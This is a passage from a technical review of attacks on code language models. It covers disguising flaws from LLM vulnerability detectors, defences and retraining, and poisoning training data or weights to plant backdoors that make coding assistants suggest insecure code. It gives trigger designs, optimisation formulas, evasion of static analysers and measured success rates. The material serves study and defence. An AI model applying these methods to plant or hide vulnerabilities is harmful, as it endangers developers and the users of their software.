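Sun and colleagues compared optimized changes with random ones and found that the benefit of optimization depends on the kind of change. Random text in a comment hid 13.2% of the flaws, compared with 91.5% for the optimized string, so the optimization clearly transferred. Optimization added little for names. Random renaming hid 7% to 30% of the flaws, depending on the detector, and transferred names hid 1% to 35%.

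Names optimized on a larger surrogate worked more often. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the success rate was 6% to 7% with surrogates of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, 26.9% with the 14-billion-parameter surrogate, and 92.6% when the names were optimized on the target itself. These results are much worse for the attacker than those Wang and colleagues got on code search, where they optimized the names for each snippet instead of reusing one string everywhere.

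For insertion alone, *A Small Leak Sinks All* (Li and Tang, 2025) used CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder to choose among six kinds of dead code, comments and print statements. It then asked three larger models whether the original and altered programs were equivalent, and counted a "no" as a successful attack. CodeLlama-7B failed on 17% to 65% of the pairs, StarCoder2-3B on 7% to 26% and StarCoder on 3% to 10%. This test differs from evading a detector because the model sees both versions and is told to ignore code that never runs.

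Li and Tang also compared which places in a program the small models are most sensitive to. The correlation was below 0.1 for most pairs of models, which is a problem for attacks such as DIP that use a surrogate model to decide where to insert code. The kinds of insertion that worked were more consistent across models, and blocks and loops that never run worked on all three small models.

Shared training data can help an attacker too. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes SCAD, an attack on authorship attribution that trains a surrogate model on data that overlaps with the target's. It worked best when 90% of the data was the same. An outsider may get close to that if the target was trained on a public dataset, but is unlikely to if a company trained it on private code.

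### Odd names and human reviewers

A strange name is the easiest of these changes to spot. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their optimized names often look unnatural and that a style checker might flag them. They assume no such check when they report their success rates. They also mention EP-Shield, a 2025 defence that uses a language model to judge and clean up suspicious names, but didn't test it.

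Attackers can adapt by choosing plausible names, but these succeeded less often in the 2023 comparison, where MHM's random names worked 57.8% of the time on average and ALERT's natural ones 20.3%. A filter that forced an attacker to switch from MHM to ALERT would therefore stop about two thirds of the successes. Wang and colleagues found that plausible names misled large language models more often than odd ones. If that holds more widely, such a filter would be less useful for those models.

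Duan and colleagues asked 12 experienced programmers to rate 330 pairs of original and altered programs for naturalness and similarity. STRIKE scored well on naturalness and about as well as ALERT and BeamAttack on similarity. CODA scored lower on both, perhaps because its edits can disturb a program's structure and indentation. The raters agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement).

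The raters saw both versions side by side and judged how natural the change looked. A reviewer usually sees only one version and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it, which is closer to what Quiring and colleagues tested. Neither study tested whether people could find the security flaw itself, though a reviewer who did would not need to notice the disguise.

Duan and colleagues also report embedding-based similarity scores. For clone detection, BeamAttack scored 98.4%, STRIKE 96.8%, ALERT 96.5%, ITGen 95.5% and CODA 94.1%. The comparison favours STRIKE because STRIKE uses much the same measure to choose its structural edits.

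### Cleaning the code before the model reads it

A defender can remove some of the attacker's changes automatically. A code formatter undoes changes to spacing and line breaks but leaves names, dead code and rewritten loops as they are. Sun and colleagues stripped all comments and preprocessor lines, such as `#ifdef`. The three attacks that use them then never succeeded, but renaming and dead branches worked as well as before.

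The side effects of removing comments are harder to judge. Comments appeared in 57% of the functions, so removing them also changed much of the harmless input. Without comments, Llama3.1-8B caught 1,685 of the unaltered vulnerable functions, up from 1,552. But this count leaves out harmless functions, on which the detector may also have raised more false alarms.

Sun and colleagues defended against renaming by making five copies of each function, randomly renaming up to two identifiers in each, and taking the majority answer. The success rate of optimized names fell from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama3.1-8B, from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra, and from 16.3% to 14.6% on StarCoder2-15B. The defense likely didn't help more in part because random renaming often misses the attacker's name. In a function with ten names, each copy has at most a 20% chance of replacing it, and the chance that at least three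 of the five copies do so is about 6%. Replacing every name with a placeholder would avoid this problem.

Large language models can also clean the code themselves. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 to remove dead code and print statements before naming a function, which lowered the attack's success rate from 21.0% to 16.6%. When GPT-4 wrote its own instructions from examples and a list of the possible changes, the rate fell to 3.9%. The same method lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 from 29.5% to 6.1%. With the defence, both models misnamed about 5% to 6% of the clean functions they had previously named correctly, which is close to the attack's remaining success rate. The instructions listed the attacker's exact methods, and nobody tested the defence against other methods.

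Letting the models answer "I don't know" was less reliable. GPT-3.5 declined to name 83% of the attacked functions but also 28% of the clean ones, while GPT-4 never declined.

A defender can also use a model that follows data through the program. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out that renaming and rearranging the control flow leave the path from the input to the vulnerable operation intact, so an agent that traces it can still find the flaw. Some newer attacks are designed to disrupt this tracing. One of them, FPA, uses a language model to add branches that call slightly altered versions of familiar functions, so that the detector follows the wrong path.

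### Retraining, and attackers who adapt

Adversarial training adds altered programs, labeled with the correct answers, to the model's training data. Duan and colleagues made such examples from half of each test set and evaluated the retrained models on successful attacks against the other half. On clone detection, CodeGPT and CodeT5 then got 89.8% and 92.2% of STRIKE's examples right. On vulnerability detection, where random guessing would get about half right, three models averaged 68.6%, compared with 55.4% after training on CODA's examples and 50.8% after training on ALERT's. Performance on clean code hardly changed.

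Those attacks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when the attacker responds to the retraining. Sun and colleagues retrained Llama3.1-8B on examples of all five of their changes, then optimized new strings against the retrained model.

| Place of the string | Flaws hidden before retraining (%) | Flaws hidden after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.0 | 0.2 |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.0 | 0.0 |
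| Macro | 65.5 | 16.9 |
| Dead branch | 86.7 | 68.2 |
| Name | 43.5 | 89.6 |

Retraining almost eliminated two of the attacks but made renaming twice as effective. Results for renaming vary with the ten functions used to find the string, but that variation is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The retrained model also caught fewer flaws in unaltered code, 24.7% instead of 31.0%. The number of flaws it still caught under every one of the five attacks rose from about 2 to about 48 out of 5,000.

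The code search model that Wang and colleagues retrained was also still vulnerable to new renamings. In both experiments the attacker had full access to the retrained model or a copy of it, so an attacker without that access would probably do less well.

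## Poisoning the training data

A data poisoner has to write the planted files before training starts, often without knowing which model will be trained on them, and usually can't correct a mistake afterwards. An evasion attacker can instead try thousands of changes on a finished model and keep whatever works. But a successful poisoner can affect people whose code the attacker never sees.

### From a public repository to a bad suggestion

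Suppose an attacker wants a coding assistant to suggest code with a path traversal flaw, which lets visitors download files from a web server that should be private. The attacker takes ordinary web programs, replaces the safe call for sending files with an unsafe one, and publishes the result. The planted files then have to get through five stages, over which the attacker has little control.

1. The model's developers choose which repositories to collect. The attacker can make a repository look popular, but can't make anyone collect it. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, put the price of a fake GitHub star at about $2 and cite 600 stars as a point at which collection can start, which comes to about $1,200. Several public code datasets have no minimum.
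2. The developers filter what they collected. They may delete duplicates, strip comments, or run a static analyser, which looks for known flaws in code without running it. The attacker can prepare for these filters but doesn't know which ones the developers use.
3. The developers train the model. They decide its size, the amount of clean data, the number of passes through the data, and any later training.
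4. A programmer asks for a suggestion. The flaw can appear only if the task suits it and, for a backdoor, if the trigger is in the file. Even then, the model picks its words partly at random, so the flaw appears only some of the time.
5. The programmer accepts the suggestion, and the flaw survives review and scanning. As Rubel and colleagues note, many such flaws are also harmless unless untrusted input can reach them.

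In the experiments below, the researchers added the planted files to the training data themselves, so the reported success rates do not account for the chance that a real developer would never collect those files.

### What can serve as a trigger

Early triggers were often dead code, meaning statements that never run. The attacker puts one in each planted function and gives all these functions the same false answer, so the model learns to link the statement with the answer. The statement can be identical every time or come from a set of templates. The attacker later adds such a statement to a program of their own, for example to get a harmless-sounding summary for a malicious function.

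Names chosen by the attacker work the same way but blend in better. With a code assistant, however, the trigger has to be something the victim will supply. It can be natural context, such as an import line, a licence notice or a company's name, or it can be the victim's code formatting style.

An attacker can also do without a trigger. If enough planted files use the unsafe call, the model may learn it as the normal way to do the task and suggest it to everyone. Schuster and colleagues did roughly this in 2021 with weak encryption. In a sense, the task itself is the trigger, so this kind of attack differs only slightly from one that relies on natural context.

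| Trigger | Who puts it in the input | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | The attacker | Similar odd lines recur in every planted file |
| Chosen names | The attacker | Someone has to compute the names for each program |
| Natural context | The victim | Clean training files contain it too |
| Coding style | The victim's formatting tool | The model has to learn to tell styles apart |
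| None | Nobody | The flaw can show up in ordinary tests |

### Leaving out a piece of the flaw

*TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to plant the same flaws in a model that completes Python code. The plain version puts the unsafe call in ordinary code, where a static analyser can find it. For one flaw, an existing rule caught every planted file. The second, Covert, puts the whole file inside a docstring, a block of documentation text that analysers usually skip. A simple text search for the unsafe call would still find it.

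TrojanPuzzle, the third version, never includes the whole unsafe call in the planted files. Suppose the call contains the word `alpha`, which also appears in an import line in most files where the call would make sense. In each planted copy, the attacker replaces `alpha` in both places with the same random word, such as `home` in one copy and `family` in the next. The model learns to copy that word from the import line into the call. When a programmer's file has the real import line, the model copies `alpha` and completes the unsafe call.

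Aghakhani and colleagues trained CodeGen, an open model with 350 million parameters, on 80,000 files, of which 160 (0.2%) were planted. The planted files came from 10 originals, each copied 16 times. They then tested the model on 40 new prompts for each of four flaws, counting a prompt as a success if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended flaw. Averaged over three training passes, the success rate was 41.9% for the plain version, 41.3% for Covert and 20.4% for TrojanPuzzle. Before the poisoned training, the model's average was about 4%.

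This measure favours the attacker, because programmers rarely look at ten suggestions, and even a small chance of a flaw in each one adds up over ten.

### Names chosen as triggers

AFRAIDOOR, the attack in Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, uses an evasion attack to make its triggers. The attacker trains a small network of their own, then renames the variables in each planted function so that the network leans towards the answer the attacker wants. For a variable that appears at the places $P_v$, the new name is

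$$t^* = \arg\min_t \frac{1}{|P_v|}\sum_{i \in P_v} g_i(t),$$

where $g_i(t)$ estimates how much the word $t$ at place $i$ would raise the network's error on the attacker's answer. The lowest value is best for the attacker. If a variable appears twice and the estimates are −0.6 and −0.2 for `data` but −0.5 and 0.3 for `buffer`, the averages are −0.4 and −0.1, so the attacker picks `data`.

Every function gets different names, so there is no single string to search for. The names also suit the false answer, so the planted examples stand out less among genuine examples with that answer.

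Yang and colleagues trained CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5 to summarize functions and predict their names. They poisoned 15,000 of the 300,000 training functions (5%). For summarization, the planted answer was a reassuring sentence about loading data safely. They describe the success rate of both AFRAIDOOR and dead-code triggers as almost perfect without a defence. After a defence removed suspicious examples, AFRAIDOOR still worked well, but dead-code triggers mostly failed.

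The answers in this case come from the code, as function names and documentation, so an outsider who publishes code can supply false ones. Poisoning a vulnerability detector this way would be harder if its developers labeled the functions themselves.

### Disguising the suggestion as well

TrojanPuzzle hides the flaw only in the training data, so a scanner can catch it once the model suggests the complete call. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeBreaker, an attack that disguises the flawed code itself, so the model learns to suggest the disguised version.

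GPT-4 repeatedly rewrites the flawed code, and the attack scores each version by

$$\text{fitness} = (1-d)\times e,$$

where $d$ is how far the syntax tree has changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $e$ is how many of three static analysers miss the flaw. A version that all three miss scores 2.7 if $d$ is 0.1 and 1.8 if $d$ is 0.4, so the search prefers small changes. Yan and colleagues then tried the results on two analysers that the search hadn't used. One of them, CodeQL, still caught up to 38% of the versions, depending on the flaw. A further round of rewriting disguises the code from GPT-4 too, usually at the cost of larger changes.

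Yan and colleagues used the same CodeGen model and again planted 160 files in 80,000, though 20 of the 160 were unaltered originals. The table covers one flaw, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. It shows how many of 400 suggestions contained a working form of the flaw when the attack was disguised from GPT-4.

| Trigger | With trigger, one pass | Without, one pass | With trigger, three passes | Without, three passes |
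|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular comment | 185 | 1 | 141 | 0 |
| An unrelated import line | 161 | 80 | 154 | 12 |
| An import line that suits the task | 175 | 31 | 116 | 12 |

TrojanPuzzle achieved between 14 and 45 in the same experiment with the comment as trigger, but a victim is unlikely to type that exact comment. The import line that suits the task is a more realistic trigger, but when it was used, the model also gave flawed suggestions to people without the trigger. Yan and colleagues think import lines are harder for the model to recognise as triggers because they resemble the ordinary code it has already learned.

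### Triggers that share no word with the flaw

TrojanPuzzle needs a trigger line that contains the missing word. Depending on the flaw, between 37% and 98% of the relevant files had one. Rubel and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, remove this restriction by teaching the model to turn one word into another. Their rule adds a fixed shift to a word's embedding:

$$M(t) = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(t) + d\big), \qquad d = \phi(t_b) - \phi(t_o).$$

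Here $\phi(t)$ is the embedding of the token $t$, $t_o$ is a token in the trigger, and $t_b$ is the token missing from the flaw. $\phi^{-1}$ gives the token nearest to a given point. Suppose the trigger's token lies at (1, 2) and the missing token at (4, 3), so the shift is (3, 1). If a planted file has a random token at (0, 5) in the trigger, the attacker puts the token nearest to (3, 6) in the unsafe call. From many such pairs, the model can learn the shift and apply it to the real trigger.

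The attacker can therefore use any line in the intended victims' files. Rubel and colleagues chose a licence notice found in 0.13% of the training files. Their planted files made up 2% of the data. They made 210 copies of each of 40 original files and left about one copy in seven safe. The table shows the percentage of suggestions that had the flaw when the trigger was present, for three sizes of CodeGen. "Copied" means TrojanPuzzle's method, which used more common licence or copyright notices, and "shifted" means the new method.

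| Flaw | Method | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Copied | 66 | 37 | 67 |
| Path traversal | Shifted | 64 | 77 | 73 |
| Weak password hashing | Copied | 68 | 2 | 19 |
| Weak password hashing | Shifted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak encryption | Shifted | 57 | 69 | 13 |
| Unsafe loading of data | Shifted | 41 | 14 | 12 |
| SQL injection | Copied | 6 | 1 | 1 |
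| Cross-site scripting | Shifted | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 12%. The largest model produced weak encryption 12% of the time without the trigger, so its 13% rate with the trigger does not count as a success.

The password attack's success rate fell from 68% to 2% because the attack depended on the model copying only the first half of a year in a copyright notice, and the larger models tended to copy the whole year.

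Rubel and colleagues also tried a trigger made of numbers that point to nearby words, so that an attacker could choose the flaw after training. Even when 10% of the data was poisoned, the trigger worked reliably only if the numbers pointed to words among the next three to five. They see no practical use for it on models of this size.

### Formatting as a trigger

Many programmers use a formatter to keep their code in a fixed style. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) use the style of one Python formatter, Yapf, as the trigger. Anyone whose editor runs Yapf then supplies the trigger without knowing it. Of the popular Python projects they checked, 68% require contributors to follow some style.

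Strictly speaking, this is model poisoning, because the attacker trains an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. But the victims supply the trigger, as in the Karlsruhe attack, and Tran and colleagues also tested mixing the poisoned examples into a larger training set.

A language model wrote about 120,000 scripts, and CodeQL sorted the flawed ones from the safe ones. The poisoned examples pair code in Yapf's style with a flawed completion, while the clean examples pair unformatted code with a safe one. Each example has a counterpart with the opposite style and outcome, so the model being trained can't rely on the subject of the script. That model also learns to write a sentence about the style before the code, and the assistant hides this sentence from the user.

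The model first learns to recognise five styles from about 100,000 real scripts. It then trains on the poisoned set for one type of flaw. Each set has between 13,600 and 32,700 examples, half of them poisoned.

The main target was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. For comparison, Tran and colleagues trained the same model with a fixed phrase as the trigger, following the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The table shows the percentage of completions that CodeQL flagged on real scripts relevant to each flaw.

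| Flaw | Unpoisoned model | Style, with trigger | Style, without | Phrase, with trigger | Phrase, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input validation | 3.4 | 90.9 | 5.8 | 90.5 | 13.2 |
| Path traversal | 3.5 | 64.8 | 5.4 | 51.1 | 4.9 |
| Command injection | 0.0 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 1.8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 95.2 | 10.0 |
| SQL injection | 4.2 | 35.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

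For input validation, the two triggers worked equally often, but the model with the style trigger produced less than half as many flaws when the trigger was absent. For command injection and SQL injection, the style trigger was far more successful. It also doesn't require anyone to type a special phrase.

The prompts without the trigger were unformatted, so the low rates in that column don't show how the model responds to code formatted with another tool, such as Black. CodeQL was also used both to select the training examples and to evaluate the results.

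The method also worked on other models. On scripts written by the language model, a poisoned Llama-3.3-70B produced flawed input validation in 95.4% of completions with the trigger and 4.0% without it. For a poisoned 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 82.5% and 9.1%.

The poisoned Qwen models lost some of their ordinary coding ability. Averaged over the five flaws, their scores fell by 6.0 points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP, two standard tests of code generation. The abstract gives a drop of less than 5%, but even the model poisoned for input validation lost 5.4 points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP.

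The attack failed when Tran and colleagues merged the two training steps. They mixed the poisoned set with the 100,000 real scripts and trained a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, on the mixture. For input validation, it wrote flawed code 3.27% of the time with or without the trigger. The same model trained in two steps had done so 97.6% of the time with the trigger and 2.8% without it. By my calculation, about 9,900 examples in the mixture, or 8%, were poisoned.

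Tran and colleagues attribute the result to the imbalance between poisoned and clean examples. The experiment may also have been faulty, because the results match those of the unpoisoned model almost exactly for every flaw they tested, which would be surprising after training on so much new data. If the result holds, a data poisoner would struggle to use this trigger, because the developers decide how to mix the data.

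### A percentage or a number?

Most of these studies measure the attacker's effort as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that some backdoors instead need roughly the same number of planted documents regardless of the dataset's size. For these backdoors, a larger dataset gives less protection than it would if the attacker had to plant more files as the dataset grew.

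Researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set, each with a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

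250 files make up 0.025% of a dataset of a million files. The next table compares this fixed number with the shares used for TrojanPuzzle and AFRAIDOOR.

| Files in the dataset | 250 files as a share | Files needed at 0.2% | Files needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.31% | 160 | 4,000 |
| 1 million | 0.025% | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 200,000 | 5 million |

Aghakhani and colleagues planted 160 poisoned files in a dataset of 80,000, or 0.2%. A fixed count of 250 would be more than they used, and it would be smaller than a 0.2% share only in datasets of more than 125,000 files.

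Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German and a chat model to comply with harmful requests. They planted the second behavior during fine-tuning, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could make up for the dilution of the poisoned data.

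None of the three goals involves code, but Aghakhani and colleagues had already run a small version of this test on code. They kept the same 160 planted files and doubled the training set to 160,000 files. The success rate fell from 41.9% to 36.3% for the plain version of the attack and hardly changed for TrojanPuzzle (20.4% to 20.0%). For path traversal, tripling the set made no significant difference either. This supports the view that an attack needs a fixed number of planted files rather than a fixed percentage of the training set, at least over that narrow range.

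The number itself probably doesn't apply to planting flaws in code. A model that produces gibberish after a phrase has learned one simple association. To plant a flaw, the attacker has to teach the model to recognise a suitable task, write working code with a particular mistake in it, and do so only when the trigger is present.

The Karlsruhe results show how a model can learn the flaw but not the trigger. When Rubel and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the data, about 840 files, the share of path traversal prompts with at least one flawed suggestion in ten roughly doubled, from 15–18% to 35–36%, with or without the trigger. At 1%, the share was 83% with the trigger and 17% without it. Since the size of the dataset stayed the same, these results don't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned files made the difference, but they do show that hundreds of files can be too few for a model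 to learn the trigger.

The number of planted files needed may also grow with the dataset when the trigger is common text. An invented phrase is rare or absent in clean data, so adding clean data doesn't teach the model to ignore it. But if a licence notice appears in 8% of files, a million clean files contain 80,000 copies of it, and ten million contain 800,000. Some of those files show the safe way to do the task. None of these studies tested this effect over a wide range of dataset sizes.

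Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In their German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as malicious actions by an agent, needs more poisoned examples. Developers can't assume that a huge dataset protects them, but it isn't established that 250 files are enough to backdoor a coding assistant.

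### One dataset, many models

Data poisoning can transfer across models through a shared dataset. If several companies train on the same public dataset, one set of planted files could affect all their models, and deleting the original repository wouldn't remove existing copies of the files.

Poisoned data can reach a model without planting a working backdoor in it. AFRAIDOOR's backdoors transferred well, since names computed on a small network worked on three larger models. TrojanPuzzle's success rate was 18.5% on a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters, close to the 20.4% on the smaller one. In the Karlsruhe study, Rubel and colleagues computed the word shifts from the smallest model's embeddings and used them on all three sizes. The path traversal attack carried over well, but the success rate for unsafe data loading fell from 41% to 12%.

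The tokenizer can matter as much as the size. The password attack relied on the year 2023 splitting into `20` and `23`, which happened because the tokenizer dated from before that year. A newer tokenizer might keep the year whole, and the model would then learn something useless to the attacker from the same planted files.

### How simple and how stealthy?

Pan and colleagues rate data poisoning as stealthy and simple to carry out, with unstable triggers and a spread that is hard to control.

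Publishing the files is simple, and in the Karlsruhe attack the target's developers do all the training, but designing files that work is harder. The attacker has to find a line that the victims use, choose a flaw that the model will learn, and guess how the tokenizer splits the words. Rare flaws seem harder to plant. Aghakhani and colleagues had the most trouble with cross-site scripting, where the unsafe call they wanted appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for path traversal.

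How well poisoned examples escape notice depends on the trigger. Yang and colleagues asked three people to find the planted functions in a sample. The participants found all of those with a fixed piece of dead code and 88.9% of those with dead code from templates, but only 4.5% of AFRAIDOOR's, even though they spent longer looking (126 minutes, against 44 and 67). Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. An automatic detector also missed most of AFRAIDOOR's examples.

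Near-duplicate files can also reveal poisoning. TrojanPuzzle's 160 files came from 10 originals, so a developer who removes near-duplicates might delete most of them. Rubel and colleagues rebuilt their attacks without near-duplicates. The copied-word attack on path traversal barely weakened, from 66% to 64%, while the shifted-word attack fell from 64% to 46%. An attacker can thus avoid this filter, though the attack sometimes becomes less effective.

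A poisoned model is often hard to tell from a clean one by its general performance. In the Karlsruhe study, HumanEval scores barely changed. A test of the targeted task can still reveal the poisoning if the model produces the flaw without the trigger. CodeBreaker's model did so in 80 of 400 suggestions after one pass with the unrelated import line.

The criticism that triggers are unstable is well supported. Their success depends on the amount of training as well as the model, and more training can help the defender. For path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten, even though the planted files were still in the data. Aghakhani and colleagues had expected the model to learn these files better with repetition.

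Style triggers still work when the victim's setup differs slightly. When Tran and colleagues changed some of Yapf's settings, the success rate for input validation on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from about 97% to about 91%. Including altered styles in the training kept it above 98%. A data poisoner could plant such variants too, but couldn't check whether they had worked until the model was released.

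Attackers can limit the spread by choosing a rare trigger, such as the licence notice in 0.13% of files, but then most users of the model will never set it off. A common import line reaches more users, but it also appears in more clean files, and someone is more likely to notice the flawed suggestions.

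## Poisoning the model itself

A model poisoner alters the model directly and can test the backdoor before releasing it, but then has to get people to use that particular model. A data poisoner depends instead on developers collecting the planted files. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by who does the training, which is the victim in data poisoning and the attacker in model poisoning.

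Attackers have three routes.

| Route | What the attacker must control | How the model reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering during pre-training | The training run, including its data and objectives | Developers download the base model and fine-tune it for their own tasks |
| Malicious fine-tuning | A copy of a finished model, and the means to train it further | Users download the model or a small add-on for it, or get it inside a code editor's plugin |
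| Direct editing | Write access to the weights | The same, or through a server that hosts the model |

Source code usually comes with a record of who changed each line, and other programmers review the changes, but model weights rarely get such scrutiny. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, point out that weights result from continuous training and that developers don't usually track their history.

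### Surviving the user's own training

People who download a base model usually fine-tune it, which changes the weights and can erase a backdoor. The attacker therefore needs weights that still contain the backdoor afterwards. Pan and colleagues give this objective, which Kurita and colleagues proposed for text models in 2020, as

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta} L_p\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big).$$

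Here $\theta$ denotes the weights the attacker publishes, $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ denotes the weights after the user fine-tunes them, and $L_p$ is the poisoning loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's answer on inputs that contain the trigger.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, the attacker's loss is $(w-1)^2$, and the user's fine-tuning halves the weight. An attacker who ignores the fine-tuning publishes $w = 1$, which becomes 0.5 and leaves a loss of 0.25. An attacker who allows for it publishes $w = 2$, which becomes 1 and leaves no loss. But if the user trains for longer and cuts the weight to a quarter, $w = 2$ also becomes 0.5. The attacker doesn't know the user's data or settings, so has to guess how much the weight will change. The formula also leaves out performance on clean inputs.

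### One base model, five later tasks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in PLBART and CodeT5 without knowing how users would fine-tune them. They chose triggers that ordinary data should rarely contain, so that later training would be unlikely to overwrite the backdoors. Starting from the published weights, they continued pre-training on three tasks, each using half clean and half poisoned examples.

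1. The model restores code in which some pieces are hidden. In the poisoned examples, a line of dead code precedes one statement. Depending on which line it is, the expected answer has a bug inserted before that statement, leaves the statement out, or changes its operator.
2. The model writes code from a description. A rare word in the description calls for either an inserted bug or changed operators.
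3. The model reduces a program to a vector, a list of numbers. For clean code, this has to match the vector from an untouched copy of the model. For code with one of two triggers, it has to be all 1s or all −1s, whatever the program does.

The third exercise lets the attacker control labels that don't exist yet. Someone who builds a vulnerability detector adds a classifier that turns the model's vector into a label. Each trigger always produces nearly the same vector, so it should always produce the same label. If the classifier is linear, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the opposite vectors $v$ and $-v$ score $w \cdot v + b$ and $-w \cdot v + b$. These scores have opposite signs unless $b$ is larger in magnitude than $w \cdot v$, so one trigger usually gives "vulnerable" and the other "safe".

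Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on clean data for five tasks. In vulnerability detection and clone detection, the triggers produced the intended label 98% to 100% of the time. On clean inputs, the poisoned models scored within about one point of the unpoisoned models.

The other three tasks produce code. The table shows the results, in percent, for CodeT5 when the trigger was meant to make it insert a bug. "Exact match" is how often the poisoned model's output was identical to the reference answer on clean inputs.

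| Task | Exact match, clean inputs | Bug inserted | Bug inserted and the rest correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java to C# | 66.7 | 96.2 | 55.2 |
| Translating C# to Java | 66.0 | 99.8 | 61.3 |
| Repairing short functions | 20.4 | 66.2 | 9.9 |
| Repairing medium-length functions | 6.6 | 64.3 | 3.6 |
| Writing Java from a description | 21.2 | 83.8 | 11.7 |

The last column is low mainly where the model was already bad at the task. Changing operators usually worked less well than inserting a bug, and succeeded only 14.1% of the time when CodeT5 wrote Java from a description.

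These figures overstate the threat from the attack on code generation. The inserted bug was always the same endless loop, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people can find and remove such faults by hand. The attacker also has to get the trigger into someone else's input, because an attacker who puts it in their own request to a code translator only gets faulty code back. A vulnerability detector is a more useful target, because the attacker already controls the program it checks.

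The backdoor's survival depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned PLBART to repair short functions at the usual learning rates, the success rate for inserting the bug fell at first and then settled at about 65%. At learning rates at least ten times higher, the success rate collapsed within roughly 1,000 steps. The label attack also fails if the user trains the model to write its answer as text, because no classifier then uses the poisoned vector.

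### The same attack through the data and through the model

In a 2021 study, Schuster and colleagues compared data and model poisoning on the same two code completion systems. One used GPT-2, which processes code as text, and the other was Pythia, an older kind of network that processes the code's syntax tree. Both learned from 2,800 popular Python repositories.

The attacker wanted the systems to suggest one of three insecure settings: an encryption mode that reveals repeated content, an outdated protocol for secure connections, or too few rounds of computation when turning a password into a key. The researchers put lines with these settings into 800 ordinary files and added more sets of files for some attacks. For data poisoning, they mixed the files into the training data and trained the system from scratch. For model poisoning, they fine-tuned an already trained system on the files alone,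 and only on the predictions the attacker cared about.

The table shows how often the insecure setting was the first suggestion, in percent.

| System and setting | Before | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-2, outdated protocol | 2.2 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 0.6 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
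| Pythia, outdated protocol | 0.0 | 39.5 | 92.7 |

Model poisoning did at least as well as data poisoning every time, but on GPT-2 it did much better for only one setting. It also made the model more confident in the insecure value. For the number of rounds, GPT-2's average confidence in that value rose from 8.0% to 24.5% after data poisoning and to 100% after model poisoning.

Controlling the training helped more when the attacker wanted to hit only one project. The poisoned files included text typical of that project, such as a comment at the top of its files, while other files showed the secure setting without that text. Averaged over the three settings, GPT-2 put the insecure choice first in 72% of the target's files and 0.4% of other files after model poisoning, compared with 45% and 24% after data poisoning, even with several times as many files. In one Pythia result, data poisoning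 did better. It succeeded for the outdated protocol in 96.7% of the target's files, compared with 58.2% for model poisoning, though the two averages cover different sets of projects.

Model poisoning slightly reduced ordinary performance. GPT-2's first five suggestions included the right completion 92.7% of the time before the attack and 91.1% to 92.4% afterwards. Data poisoning caused no meaningful loss. An attacker who controls the training can also avoid the loss by mixing the poisoned files into the full training set and retraining from scratch, but the backdoor is then no stronger than one from data poisoning.

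These systems are small and old, and the test used each poisoned model without further training by the user. The comparison still isolates what an attacker gains by controlling the training, because both attacks used the same target systems and insecure settings.

### Poisoned adapters

Many users now download an adapter, a small file of changes to a base model they already have, instead of a whole fine-tuned model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 16, the adapter stores 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

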